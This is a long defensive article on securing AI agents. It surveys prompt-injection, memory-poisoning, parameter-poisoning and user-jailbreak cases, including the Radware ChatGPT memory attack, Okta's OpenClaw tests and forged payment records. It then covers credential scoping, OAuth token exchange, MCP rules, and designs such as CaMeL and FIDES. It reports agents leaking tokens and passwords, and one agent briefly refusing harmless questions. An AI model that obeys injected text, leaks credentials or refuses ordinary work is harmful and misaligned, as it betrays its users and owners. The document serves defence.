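ChatGPT keeps such notes about its users, and Radware showed in the same set of tests that a file could alter them. The user gave ChatGPT a file to read, and text in the file led it to save two rules in its memory. The first was to read a certain email from the attacker whenever the user wrote something, and to follow the instructions in it. The second was to save any sensitive information the user mentioned. The user's only mistake was sharing the file once, but from then on ChatGPT carried out the attacker's task before answering each message, even in new chats. It used the mailbox access that the user had granted and its own permission to edit its memory.

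OpenAI had foreseen part of this danger. It prevented a chat that had used connected accounts from then using memory, and it stopped ChatGPT from opening an attacker's links from memory. But Radware found that a chat could still use memory first and connected accounts afterward. OpenAI's December repair covered the flaws that Radware had reported, but restricting links can't prevent every attack that uses a poisoned memory. In another demonstration, the researchers changed a user's stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice without any data leaving the system.

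Memory poisoning also makes an attack harder to investigate, because the harmful call may come weeks after the text that caused it, in a conversation that shows nothing suspicious. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the security company Conscia says that most demonstrations so far have come from researchers and that attackers don't yet use the technique widely. He advises recording where and when each memory originated, and warns that testing an assistant in a single session reveals little about how it will behave after weeks of accumulating memories.

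### The right tool with the wrong arguments

In all of these attacks, the agent takes an action its user didn't ask for, and a careful observer could notice the extra step. *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks without an extra step, which it calls parameter poisoning. The agent calls the function the user wanted, but the attacker's text has changed one of the arguments. In the paper's example, an agent has to transfer money to a payee whose account number is in a protected record. The attacker can't alter the record but can write other text that the agent reads, and the agent sends the money to the account given in that text.

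Injected text doesn't have to contain an instruction. A false statement that a supplier has changed banks may be enough, as it often is with human bookkeepers, and a detector that looks for commands will miss it. Developers also can't simply forbid agents to take tool-call arguments from outside text, because a user who asks an agent to pay a bill wants it to take the amount from the bill.

Wang and colleagues therefore define authority separately for each source and each fact. For a user's task *T*, a source *r* and a fact *f*:

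*A*<sub>*T*</sub>(*r*, *f*) = 1 if the task allows *r* to settle *f*, and 0 if it does not.

A tool-call argument is poisoned when it relies on a fact from a source that has no authority over it. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill, the bill may be an authoritative source for the amount but not for the account that receives the money. If the user had only asked for a summary of their mail, the same bill might not be an authoritative source for anything.

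An attacker can make a legitimate tool call harmful by changing one detail. Suppose a customer of the shop returns a £15 cable but gives the order number of a £900 laptop that he has kept. He is entitled to a refund and the assistant was going to make one, but the order number is wrong. His email can establish what he is asking for, but only the shop's returns records can establish which goods came back. The assistant has no tool for reading those records, so it has to rely on what the customer says.

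Wang and colleagues built 144 pairs of test cases set in banking, workplace chat, travel and office work. Each pair used the same task with and without the attacker's text, and an attack succeeded if the agent executed a call containing the attacker's chosen value. With no defence, 134 of the 144 attacks succeeded against Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, and 83 against OpenAI's older GPT-4o. Spotlighting, which marks outside text as data, reduced the successes on Qwen to 100 but slightly increased them on GPT-4o. The team's own defence, which traces each argument to its source before the call runs, reduced the successes on Qwen to 13, but the number of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 130 to 119.

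The figures are a poor guide to how often a leading agent would fail, because the team wrote both the cases and the defence, and neither model is among today's strongest. They do show that a defence against injected instructions can miss injected facts.

### When the user is the attacker

A jailbroken agent can do harm directly, using authority that the user lacks, whereas a jailbroken chatbot produces text its developer wanted withheld, and the harm depends on what somebody does with it. Suppose the shop lets customers use the assistant through a chat window, while the assistant still holds the payments key. A customer who talks it into breaking the refund rules gets money, and the payments service doesn't check the customer's identity because the request arrives with the shop's key.

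Safety training is also less useful here than it is for a chatbot. Developers train models to refuse requests that would be harmful from almost anyone, such as requests for help building a weapon. A refund is an ordinary request, and whether the shop should pay it depends on the shop's rules and the facts of the order. The model's only information about either is the text in its context. The customer can dispute the rules, lie about the facts or claim to be a manager, and he can try again after each failure. A filter for harmful language won't catch a polite request for a £40 refund.

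An attacker may also learn from each failed attempt. Amit (2026) argues in *From Recon to Free Flights* that strong attacks on agents begin with reconnaissance. The attacker asks how the agent handles refunds, tries requests near the limit of what it allows, and infers its rules and tools from the wording of its refusals. He also learns what he needs to fake from explanations that help honest customers.

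### An attacker in the user's place

Some attackers start as outsiders and take over the channel through which the user gives instructions. Kirk and Daly (2026) included this case in their tests of OpenClaw for the identity-management company Okta, reported in *Phishing the agent*. OpenClaw is open-source software that runs an agent on the user's computer, using a model the user chooses. The agent can read and write files, search the web and, if the user permits it, run commands. Many users direct it from their phones through a messaging service.

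The test assumed that the owner had given the agent full access to a Mac, including the Keychain, where passwords are stored, and that an attacker had taken over the owner's Telegram account. The agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed that an OAuth token shouldn't appear in the chat and displayed it on the computer's screen instead. But anyone who controlled the chat could also reset the agent's memory. After a reset, the agent had no record of what it had put on the screen, and it sent the attacker a screenshot.

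Many defences against prompt injection would not apply here. Training a model to rank the user's instructions above anything in an email doesn't help when the attacker's words arrive as the user's instructions, and a request for confirmation would have gone to the attacker. Better protection of the Telegram account would have helped, as would denying the agent access to the Keychain. In IT Brew's *How Okta exposed open source AI agents’ security flaws*, Kirk recommends limiting what agents can reach. He also says that tricking an agent takes slow, patient work.

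The other tests gave mixed results. An agent on Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as a helpdesk administrator, retrieved a Wi-Fi password and sent it to the attacker over Telegram. It could do so because the user had earlier chosen "always allow" for certain Keychain items. Another agent handed over a test Gmail account's refresh token, which a program uses to obtain new access tokens. It then immediately warned that the token was no longer safe and that the user should revoke it. In other cases, agents built on Claude noticed that a request looked malicious, refused it, and stayed cautious for the rest of the chat. One became so cautious that it temporarily refused to answer harmless questions.

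The most striking leak involved no attacker. An agent filling in an enquiry form on a mock website for a pie business entered all its stored credentials in the email address field. The agent ran on a small model whose makers had deliberately left out the usual restrictions, so the leak reveals little about mainstream models, but it shows how much the choice of model can matter.

Kirk and Daly describe individual tests and don't say how often each result occurred. The assumption of full access to the computer also favoured the attacker, and Okta sells the kind of access control they recommend. Even so, the test with the stolen chat account supports the modest conclusion that an agent's owner must protect every channel through which the agent takes orders as carefully as the credentials it holds.

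An attacker can sometimes imitate the user without stealing an account. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that Manifold Security found a flaw that allowed this in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant starts any of nine built-in tasks when the user clicks, but it didn't check that a click came from a person. Another browser extension could therefore fake a click and make the assistant read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. If the user had turned on the mode that lets the assistant act without asking, it would read them silently.

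### Forged history

The Okta test worked partly because the researchers could erase the record of what the agent had done. A user may also be able to add events that never happened, because the agent's software sends the model the conversation on each turn and the model has no separate memory to check it against. The user might type text that resembles a tool result. If the application lets the user's browser send back the earlier conversation, he could also edit that conversation directly.

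Amit explains the danger with Varda, an invented AI travel agent that can search for flights, take payments and make bookings. Varda's instructions forbid it to confirm a booking without a successful payment on record, and its booking function requires a transaction number. But Varda looks for the payment record in the conversation, and the model supplies the transaction number. If an attacker gets a false payment result into the conversation, the model can treat the rule as satisfied and call the booking function with a number that no payment produced.

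If the booking service accepts any number in the right format, the attacker gets a free flight, but if it looks the number up among the company's payments, it finds no match and refuses. Amit concludes that every service behind an agent must check such facts in its own records and never rely on the agent to have checked them. Since Varda is fictional, the example can't show how many real agents would accept a forged payment. The conclusion doesn't depend on how many would, because even a model that nearly always spots forgeries would be a poor substitute for looking up the payment.

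The shop's refund rule has the same weakness. If the shop tells the assistant to refund only returned goods, the rule governs how the model should respond to its input. The payments service doesn't enforce the rule, so it will refund an order even if the goods never came back.

### Why each call can pass the checks

Any of these attack routes can end in a tool call that the agent's credentials permit. The table shows how each one leads the shop's assistant to make such a call.

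| Route | What the attacker supplies | What the assistant does | Why the service accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetched content | An email to the shop | Replies with other customers' addresses | The mailbox token can read every message and send mail to anyone |
| Developer channel | Text in an outside project that the shop later copies | Changes the website's code | The repository token can change files in all 40 repositories |
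| Tool description | New wording for the connector's file-reading function | Mails source code to an outsider | The tokens allow it to read the files and to send the mail |
| Stored text | An old email that a later search brings up | Refunds the attacker's order while answering someone else | The payments key covers every order |
| Altered argument | The wrong order number | Refunds the laptop instead of the cable | The payments key covers both orders |
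| Jailbreak in a customer chat | False claims or a forged record | Pays a refund that the shop's rules forbid | The payments service doesn't know the shop's rules |

Each service receives only its own part of an attack. In the GitHub case, the agent read an issue, read a private repository and opened a pull request, all of which the user might have wanted in another context. The sequence became a theft because the agent followed a stranger's suggestion and copied private data from the repository into the pull request. GitHub received three valid requests from one account. The agent's software was better placed to detect the attack because it had the user's original request, the text of the issue and the full list of calls.

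Guan's attacks differ in that the attacker himself sends the requests once a key has leaked, so the service might notice an unfamiliar address or an unusual pattern of use. But in these attacks too, the agent disclosed the key through permitted actions, such as running a command and posting a comment.

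## Limiting what the credentials allow

The calls in those attacks succeeded because a credential allowed them. An owner can change what a credential allows without modifying the model, and the receiving service will enforce the new limits regardless of what the agent has read.

### Whose authority the agent uses

An agent can approach a service as its user, as itself, or as itself acting for a user.

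Many personal assistants act as the user, like the agent in the GitHub attack. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* calls this impersonation. Within the rights the token covers, the service can't tell the agent from the user. Impersonation is easy to set up, but the service logs everything the agent does as the user's own actions. If an employee's assistant forwards contracts to a stranger, the mail log will show only that the employee's account sent them.

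An agent with its own account leaves a clearer log, and the owner can give that account fewer rights than any employee has. This suits work that nobody starts in person, such as answering the shop's email. The arrangement becomes dangerous when people with different rights share one agent. Corgea, a security company, warns that a server using its own broad privileges instead of the requester's can give a low-privilege user data they shouldn't see. Hardy's compiler likewise used its own rights instead of the user's when it overwrote the billing file.

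The remaining option is delegation, in which the agent keeps its own identity and its token also names the person it is acting for. Suppose the shop gives logged-in customers a chat assistant that can look up orders. With a delegated token, the orders service can restrict the assistant to the orders of the customer named in the token. A customer who jailbreaks the assistant still can't see anyone else's orders, because the restriction depends on her login and not on what she tells the model.

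Delegation wouldn't work for the shop's email, because the sender hasn't logged in and an email address is weak proof of identity. The assistant should use its own account there.

### How a token records delegation

RFC 8693 (Jones et al.) defines how a program trades one token for another. The shop's chat window could use this exchange.

1. The customer logs in, and the chat software receives a token that identifies her.
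2. The software sends this token to the authorization server as the "subject token", along with an "actor token" that identifies the assistant. It names the service it wants to call and the scope it needs.
3. The server checks both tokens and decides whether the assistant may act for this customer. Her token can include a field called `may_act`, which names a party allowed to do so.
4. The server issues a new token for the orders service.

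The new token might be a JSON Web Token, which is a set of named fields that the issuer normally signs so that nobody can alter them unnoticed. Its contents could look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "shop-login",
  "aud": "orders-service",
  "sub": "customer-4821",
  "act": { "sub": "support-assistant" },
  "scope": "orders:read",
  "exp": 1791370860
}
```

The `sub` field identifies the customer, and `act` identifies the assistant as the party using her authority. The other fields give the issuer, the service that should accept the token, the permitted action, and the expiry time in seconds since 1970. If the software omits the actor token, the exchange can produce only an impersonation token.

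When one agent hands work to another, a further exchange can put the earlier actor inside the new `act` field, which preserves the chain of delegation. The standard requires services to ignore these earlier actors when deciding whether to allow a request. The chain helps an investigator afterwards, but it doesn't stop a request that began with an untrustworthy agent.

The exchange also leaves the customer's original token valid, so the chat software must keep that token away from the agent. If the authorization server doesn't make programs prove their identity, a thief could trade one stolen token for others.

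Support for delegation is uneven. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) argues that existing standards provide the parts but no consistent way to represent an agent acting for a person, so companies use their own conventions. It is an individual proposal and not yet a standard. Owners should therefore test whether each receiving service reads the `act` field, because a service that ignores it may treat the assistant's request as the customer's own.

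### Scope, lifetime and audience

A delegated token records who is acting, but a hijacked agent can still use it. Jones and colleagues suggest restricting the token's scope and lifetime to reduce the potential for abuse.

Narrowing a credential's scope is the most useful of these measures because it works against every kind of attacker. Owners often do this by issuing separate credentials for reading and writing. If one agent holds both in the same session, however, an attacker who controls it can use both. The separation protects against a hijacked agent only if the agent that reads outside text has no access to the write credential, for instance because a different program sends email after an employee approves it.

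A short lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen token. In one of the standard's examples, the new token lasts 60 seconds. A short lifetime does little against a hijacked agent, since the agent's software will fetch a new token whenever the old one expires. It also does little if the thief gets the refresh token, which one agent handed over in Okta's tests.

A token should also be valid for only one service, called its audience. Under the RFC 8707 standard, a program requesting a token names the service it will use the token with. The authorization server records that service in the token, and every other service should refuse the token. Suppose the company behind the shop's repository connector receives a token for its own server and tries it on the shop's mailbox. The mail service should refuse it, but this protection works only if the authorization server supports the feature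 and the mail service checks the audience.

### Theft and misuse in place

These measures work differently because an attacker can misuse a credential in two ways. He can steal it and use it from his own computer, as Guan could have done with the keys that coding agents disclosed, or he can get the agent to make a call with it, as in the GitHub attack.

A broker, also called a credential proxy, defends against theft by holding the secret in a separate program and attaching it to the agent's outgoing requests. For example, the agent sends a request to read a mailbox without a token, the broker adds the token and forwards the request, and the agent receives only the reply. The broker should attach each secret only to requests for the service it belongs to. Otherwise, an attacker could get the agent to send a request to the attacker's server, and the broker would include the secret.

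Guan's attacks showed that an agent able to run commands can fetch a key that was never in its context. Docker, whose product isolates coding agents, notes that such an agent normally runs with its user's file permissions and credentials, and that nothing checks the model's decision before the command runs. The broker therefore has to run where the agent's commands can't reach it.

Prismor's *TrapDoor* describes a simpler method that is weaker in this respect. The model writes a placeholder, a small program replaces it with the real secret just before the command runs, and a filter removes the secret from the output. Prismor reports no leaks in its test of ordinary use. However, the secret is briefly present in the process that runs the command, and a filter that looks for its exact text could miss an encoded copy. An attacker who chooses the command might also send the secret elsewhere without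 printing it.

Even a perfect broker doesn't stop misuse in place, because it will attach the payments key to a wrongful refund like any other.

| Measure | Against a thief who has the credential | Against an attacker who controls the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | Limits what he can do | Limits what he can do |
| Separate credentials for reading and writing | A stolen read token can't write | Helps only if the agent can't use both |
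| Short lifetime | Limits how long he can do it | Little help, because the software gets a new token |
| One audience | Keeps him out of other services | No help, because the agent calls the right service |
| Broker | Makes theft through the agent much harder | No help unless the broker also refuses some requests |

### What MCP requires

When agents use outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), their security depends on how both the client and the server handle tokens. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets the rules, and the Agentic AI Foundation describes the 28 July version as the latest. Authorization is optional, but servers that support it and are reached over the web should follow the specification. Servers that run on the user's own computer and communicate directly with the agent's software should take their credentials from the environment, the settings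 that the computer passes to a program when it starts. The token rules below therefore don't protect many locally run servers.

A web-based MCP server that follows the specification refuses a first request that has no token and indicates which authorization server to use. The client must then name the MCP server in its request for a token, even if the authorization server ignores that information. The MCP server must check that each token it receives was meant for it, and must not accept or pass on any other token.

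The ban on forwarding tokens matters because many MCP servers are intermediaries. For example, a repository connector receives a request from the agent and then calls the repository service. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), the connector can't forward the token it received from the agent's software. It must use a separate token from the repository service's authorization server. Forwarding would undermine the rule that each token has one audience, and Corgea adds that it can bypass the receiving service's scope checks, request limits and logging.

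Some intermediaries create another confused deputy problem. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes an MCP server that uses the same identity with an outside service for every client. Once a user has approved that identity, the outside service may record the approval in a cookie and not ask again. A malicious client can exploit this to gain access that the user never approved. The specification requires such servers to get the user's consent for each client that registers automatically. It now discourages automatic registration but keeps it for compatibility with older systems.

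The rules on scope are less strict. Clients should request only the scopes they need, and servers should indicate which scopes a request requires. If a token proves too narrow, the server should name the missing scopes, and the client can request a new token that adds them to the existing ones. This saves the user from approving broad access at the start, but the token accumulates scopes, and nothing in the procedure removes them. A hijacked agent could also trigger such a request, and a user who is used to approving them may approve that one too. A client that acts on its own behalf may abort instead of requesting more scopes. Aborting is the better choice for the shop's unattended assistant, because the shop already knows what access it needs.

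The specification also recommends short-lived access tokens. AuthZed, which sells authorization software, objects that MCP's use of OAuth provides a way to check that a token is valid but not to decide whether it should give access to a particular record. The objection is fair, but the service that receives the token has to make that decision, and no protocol for issuing tokens could settle it.

### How often secrets leak

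Credentials for agents often end up in files that anyone can read. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub in 2025. Google API keys were the most common among those that worked, followed by database connection details. Passwork's *The state of secrets sprawl in 2026* says GitGuardian confirmed that 8.8% of the 24,008 secrets, or about 2,100, were valid when it found them. More may have worked, since GitGuardian can't test every type automatically.

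GitGuardian found that the documentation for MCP servers often recommends putting credentials directly into configuration files, so developers who did this were often following instructions. Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* suggests instead that the client obtain an OAuth token when it needs one and keep it in a vault, a store built for secrets.

Help Net Security's *Hardcoded MCP credentials found in public GitHub files* (2026) reports that Hush Security examined about 82,000 public configuration files and found a secret written directly into 12% of the places meant for one. Where Hush could classify the scope, 53% of the credentials gave access to an entire organisation, account, workspace or database. Where it could establish an expiry policy, 80% didn't expire by default. Hush didn't try to use any of them, so some may already have been invalid. Deleting a secret from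 a file leaves it in the repository's history, so only replacing it at the service that issued it ends the exposure.

Owners are slow to change secrets. GitGuardian checked secrets that had been valid in 2022 and found that 64% still worked four years later. It attributes the delay to fear that changing a secret will break something in production.

A feature meant to spare users repeated approval requests caused another leak. iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets* reports on research by the security company Apiiro. When a user permanently approved a command in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the software could save the exact command in a settings file, including any password in it. Apiiro found 104,185 copies of this file on public GitHub, of which 1,122 contained at least one real secret. Two popular secret scanners both missed the same 215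 of these. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that the software tells Git to ignore the file, so people must have added the public copies by hand. That explains how the files became public, but the passwords were also stored unencrypted on developers' computers, where malicious software could look for them.

These companies sell tools for finding or managing secrets, and their counts don't show how many of the secrets were abused. The counts also cover only public files. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 5.6% of public repositories and 32.2% of internal ones, which matters for an agent like the shop's that can read 40 of them.

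An agent can also leak secrets without an attacker. Udinmwen (2026), in *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak*, reported such a case in November. An AI coding assistant doing a routine code review couldn't find its configuration file and collected settings, including live passwords, from across the computer. Over ten sessions, it repeatedly read entire configuration files, exposing production passwords and tokens for a personnel system. If another company runs the model, everything the agent reads goes to that company. A broker would have prevented this leak only if the owner had also removed the passwords from the files.

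### The theft of tokens from Context AI

According to Context AI's *Security Update* (2026), an intruder apparently used a stolen OAuth token to enter the Google Workspace (business email and office programs) of Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications. Context AI had offered consumers a workspace in which AI agents could act in their other applications. In March 2026 it discovered the intruder in its cloud systems, and in April it learned that the intruder had probably taken some users' OAuth tokens. At least one Vercel employee had signed up for Context AI's product with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions.

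According to Vercel (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Google account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and from there reached Vercel's internal systems. The attacker decrypted settings that customers had not marked as sensitive, which could include API keys and database passwords. Vercel told affected customers to replace these secrets and warned that stolen secrets could still work after a project was deleted. It closed the incident on 16 October.

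This was token theft, and neither company describes anyone manipulating an agent through text. Training the model to resist injections would have made no difference. The companies agree on the attacker's path but emphasize different failures. Context AI points to Vercel's settings, which apparently let an employee grant such broad access to company data, while Vercel traces the breach to Context AI's security. The breach required both failures. A narrower grant would have given the thief access to less, and an administrator can often block such grants by restricting which outside applications employees may connect.

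The case also shows a cost of brokers, since any system that holds many people's tokens is an attractive target.

### Narrowing the shop's credentials

To estimate what the shop could gain, suppose its mailbox holds five years of customer email at 200 messages a day, or 365,000 messages. Suppose also that 20,000 orders, averaging £60, can still be refunded, and that the assistant pays about 15 refunds a day, three of them over £50.

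The shop moves its help articles into their own repository and issues a read-only token for it. It moves email older than 30 days to an archive that the assistant can't open. It replaces the mailbox token with one credential for reading and another for sending up to 300 messages a day. The new payments key allows refunds of up to £50, with a maximum of one per order and 20 a day.

| Credential | Largest loss before | Largest loss after |
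|---|---|---|
| Mailbox, reading | 365,000 messages | 6,000 messages at any one time |
| Mailbox, sending | Fraudulent mail to any number of people | 300 fraudulent messages a day |
| Repository | The code in 40 repositories, and malicious changes to the website | Help articles that customers can already read |
| Payments | £1.2 million | £1,000 a day until somebody notices |

The limit of one refund per order is easy to forget. Without it, an attacker could recover the price of a £900 laptop in 18 refunds of £50, all within one day's allowance.

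Moving the help articles also removes a source of hostile text, because the assistant no longer reads code copied from outside projects. Two sources remain (customer emails and the connector's descriptions), as do three harms (leaked customer data, fraudulent mail and false refunds), so the 15 combinations of source and harm in the original inventory fall to six.

The mailbox is still the weakest point, because the same agent holds both mailbox credentials and can leak customers' data in a reply.

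Some services don't offer limits this fine. If the payments company issues only keys that can refund any order, the shop can keep the key in a small service of its own, a broker that also refuses requests that exceed the limits. The limits would then bind the assistant, but not a thief who stole the real key from the broker.

### What a scope can't express

The payments key can limit a refund to £50, but it can't ensure that only customers who deserve a refund get one. A service can check the amount and the order number against fixed limits because both are in the request, but the request doesn't establish whether the customer returned the goods. If the shop has recorded the return, software can look it up during the call, but this check is a rule about the current task, not a property of the key. If a customer claims that a cup arrived broken, there may be no record to look up.

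An attacker can therefore still get small amounts by lying, and 20 successful liars could take the day's whole £1,000 allowance, so honest customers would have to wait. Narrow credentials reduce a possible disaster to a loss the shop can plan for, but the shop still has to decide how much fraud it can bear.

### What the limits cost

Some of these changes remove useful functions. Staff must handle the three daily refunds above £50. The assistant can't find a complaint from two months ago, so a customer who refers to it must explain it again or wait for an employee. After Christmas, when many people return presents, the assistant may reach its limit of 20 refunds by mid-morning. Somebody then has to raise the limit, and should remember to lower it again.

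The shop also has more administrative work, because it now has four credentials instead of three, and each needs an owner, a record of its purpose and a plan for replacing it. Short-lived tokens reduce the work of replacing secrets by hand, but if the authorization server fails, the assistant stops too. If the limits are too tight, staff will get used to granting exceptions or will issue a broader credential to get their work done.

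The shop should first remove the assistant's power to alter code, which it doesn't need. The refund limits take staff a little time each day and reduce the largest possible loss from £1.2 million to £1,000 a day. Restricting the mailbox takes more work and still leaves thousands of messages exposed. A shop of this size could reasonably put off token exchange until it opens the chat window to customers.

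## Designing the agent so that untrusted text cannot choose its actions

Even with narrower credentials, a stranger's email can lead the shop's assistant to put other customers' details in a reply, because the model that reads the email also chooses the next tool call. Several designs separate these two jobs. Training a model or filtering its input makes it harder to fool, but these designs assume that an attacker can still fool any model that reads his text, so they limit what a fooled model can do.

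### Two models instead of one

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an assistant into two language models and a controller, which is ordinary software. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but it never sees untrusted content. The quarantined model reads untrusted content but has no tools. The controller runs both models and stores their results under names such as `VAR1`.

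If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model has the controller fetch the email and store it as `VAR1`. It then has the controller run the quarantined model to summarize `VAR1`, store the summary as `VAR2`, and show `VAR2` to the user. An instruction hidden in the email can corrupt the summary, but it never reaches the privileged model. The controller may pass the quarantined model's answer to the privileged model only if it can check that answer, for example against a few fixed categories.

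Willison called his solution "pretty bad". It is harder to build and less pleasant to use than an ordinary assistant, and one careless feature that passes raw text to the privileged model undoes the protection. An attacker could also use a summary to persuade the user to copy private data into the attacker's website by hand.

Researchers at Google DeepMind later found another flaw, as Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. In their example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the notes of their last meeting. The privileged model plans the right steps and has the quarantined model find the address. An attacker who can write in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead, and the assistant then sends the document there. Separating the models doesn't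 prevent this attack, which is the parameter poisoning that Wang and colleagues studied.

### Six patterns and what each gives up

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the rule that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must have no way to trigger a harmful action. They think general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to follow this rule reliably, so each of their six patterns limits what the agent can do in order to protect it.

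| Pattern | What is fixed before the agent reads untrusted text | What the text can still do | What the agent can no longer do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | A list of permitted actions, from which the model picks | Nothing through tool results, which the model never sees | React to the result of an action |
| Plan-then-execute | The list of tool calls | Change the content of those calls | Change its plan after reading |
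| Map-reduce | A narrow question about each document, which an isolated model answers | Falsify the answer about its own document | Tasks that don't split up by document |
| Dual model | Which model may call tools | Falsify what the quarantined model extracts | Let the main model read what it handles |
| Code-then-execute | A complete program | Falsify the data the program uses | Take steps the program didn't foresee |
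| Context minimisation | A query made from the user's request, after which the software deletes the request | Influence the query | Word its answer in light of everything the user wrote |

Plan-then-execute still gives an attacker considerable influence over what the agent does. If the user asks for today's schedule to go to his boss, the agent plans one call to read the calendar and one to email the boss. An attacker who plants a calendar entry can't add a call, but can change the content of the email. Map-reduce gives an attacker less influence. An agent collecting a month's invoices can send each file to a separate, isolated model that returns only whether the file is an invoice. An attacker can get a malicious file counted as an invoice, but could have done the same by sending a fake one.

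The choice also depends on who the attacker is. For an email assistant, whose user has no reason to attack it, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest a fixed plan, a program or the dual-model pattern, because a stranger's email should rarely affect which actions the assistant takes or in what order. For a shop's chatbot, where the person typing may be hostile, they suggest an action selector or context minimisation. If a customer asks for a quote on a car and tries to talk the chatbot into a large discount, the software can turn the request into a database query and delete the original message before the model writes the answer.

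### CaMeL

CaMeL is a system of the code-then-execute kind. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues described it in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, which appeared at the SaTML conference in 2026. It keeps Willison's two models and adds a record of where each value came from. In Willison's account, it works like this:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and turns it into a program in a restricted version of Python, a common programming language. It never sees untrusted content.
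2. A purpose-built interpreter runs the program.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, such as an address, the quarantined model extracts it and has to return it in a set format.
4. The interpreter tracks which values derive from which others. It tags each value with its source and with who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these tags against the owner's policies. One policy might be that the program can send email only to a trusted address. If the address isn't trusted, the system can ask the user for approval.

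The designers call the tags capabilities. Hardy used that word for something that authorised whoever held it, but these tags describe data. In the example of Bob's document, the address comes from the meeting notes, so the interpreter asks before sending anything there unless the policies already list the address as trusted.

Extracting a value is easier than writing a program, so a smaller quarantined model may be enough. If it runs on the user's own computer, the company that runs the larger model never receives the user's mail.

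### A poisoned email in the shop

Suppose the shop rebuilds its assistant this way, and customers send refund requests to a separate address. The staff's standing request is to refund the order each customer asks about and then reply. The privileged model might write this program:

```
email   = get_email(message_id)
order   = ask_quarantined_model("Which order is this about?",
                                email, output="order number")
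refund(order)
article = get_help_article("refunds")
reply   = ask_quarantined_model("Draft a reply.", email, article)
send_email(to=email.sender, body=reply)
```

A customer returns a £15 cable and emails to ask for a refund, but gives the order number for £45 headphones he has kept. He also hides a line in the email telling the assistant to search the mailbox for other customers' addresses and include them in its reply.

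The hidden line fails because the privileged model wrote the program without seeing the email, and nothing in the program searches the mailbox. The quarantined model may well try to follow the line, but it has no tools and receives only this email and a help article that any customer can read. At worst, it writes a strange reply, which goes to the attacker. If the attacker had forged the sender's address, though, the shop would have sent his text to someone else under its own name, so the program should reply only to senders that the mail server has authenticated.

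The false order number is harder to stop, because the program needs an order number and can get it only from the email. The interpreter knows where the number came from, but the result depends on the shop's policy for refunds:

- If the policy accepts no order number from an email, the fraud fails, but so does every honest request. Staff would have to approve all 12 of the day's refunds under £50.
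- If the policy accepts any order that the sender placed, nobody can use another customer's order. The headphones are the attacker's own order, however, so he gets £45 for goods he kept.
- If the policy requires a matching entry in the returns records, the fraud fails and honest refunds go through. The shop would first have to connect those records, and the same check would protect an ordinary agent just as well.

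CaMeL can establish that a customer supplied the order number, but not whether he told the truth.

The fixed program also makes the assistant less helpful. If a customer asks for a refund and mentions that another parcel is going to her old address, the program pays the refund and does nothing about the parcel.

### FIDES and information-flow control

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that doesn't need a complete program in advance. Its planner, the model that proposes tool calls, decides one step at a time, as in an ordinary agent. FIDES protects the planner with information-flow control, which labels data and restricts where it can go.

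Each piece of data has an integrity label and a confidentiality label. The integrity label is T (trusted) or U (untrusted), depending on whether an outsider could have written the data. The confidentiality label is the set of people who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the labels combine as follows, where ⊔ means "combined with" and ∩ means "the people in both sets":

- Integrity: T ⊔ T = T, but T ⊔ U = U and U ⊔ U = U.
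- Confidentiality: *R*₁ ⊔ *R*₂ = *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂.

Anything derived even partly from untrusted text is therefore untrusted, and only people who may read both of two sources may read a text that combines them. If Ana and the staff may read one message, and Ben and the staff may read another, only the staff may read a text that draws on both.

The planner's context has labels too. Once the planner reads an untrusted email, its whole context becomes untrusted, and so does every call it proposes from then on. Before a call runs, ordinary software checks it against the rules that the owner has set for that tool. Costa and colleagues give two basic rules:

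- For an action with consequences, the decision to make the call and all its arguments must be trusted. The owner can exempt an argument, for instance so that a trusted decision to send a message can carry untrusted text.
- For a call that sends data out, everyone who would receive the data must be among its permitted readers.

The software refuses any tool call that breaks one of that tool's rules. If an injected instruction led the shop's assistant to put Ben's address in a reply to Ana, the second rule would stop the reply. The false order number raises the same problem as it does in CaMeL. The software refuses the refund if order numbers must be trusted and pays it if the shop has exempted them from that requirement.

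With these rules alone, an agent could do little after reading its first email. FIDES therefore uses variables to store any data that would make the context untrusted, as in the dual-model pattern. The planner can pass a variable to a tool without reading it, have a quarantined model extract something from it, or open it. If the planner opens the variable, its later calls come from an untrusted context, and the software blocks those that require a trusted one.

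As a compromise, the planner can require the quarantined model to answer only yes or no. A one-bit answer is very unlikely to carry an injection, so the owner may let the planner act on it. For example, an agent that handles meeting requests can ask whether the new emails contain one. If the answer is yes, the agent has the quarantined model extract the details and passes them to the calendar without the planner reading them.

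The confidentiality guarantee covers data that the agent copies into a call, but not what someone could infer from which calls it makes. Suppose the assistant sends one standard reply to customers the shop suspects of fraud and another to everyone else. Neither text is secret, but a customer who knows both can tell whether the shop suspects him. In practice, preventing this would mean forbidding the agent to send anything public after reading anything private, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

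### AgentDojo and the test results

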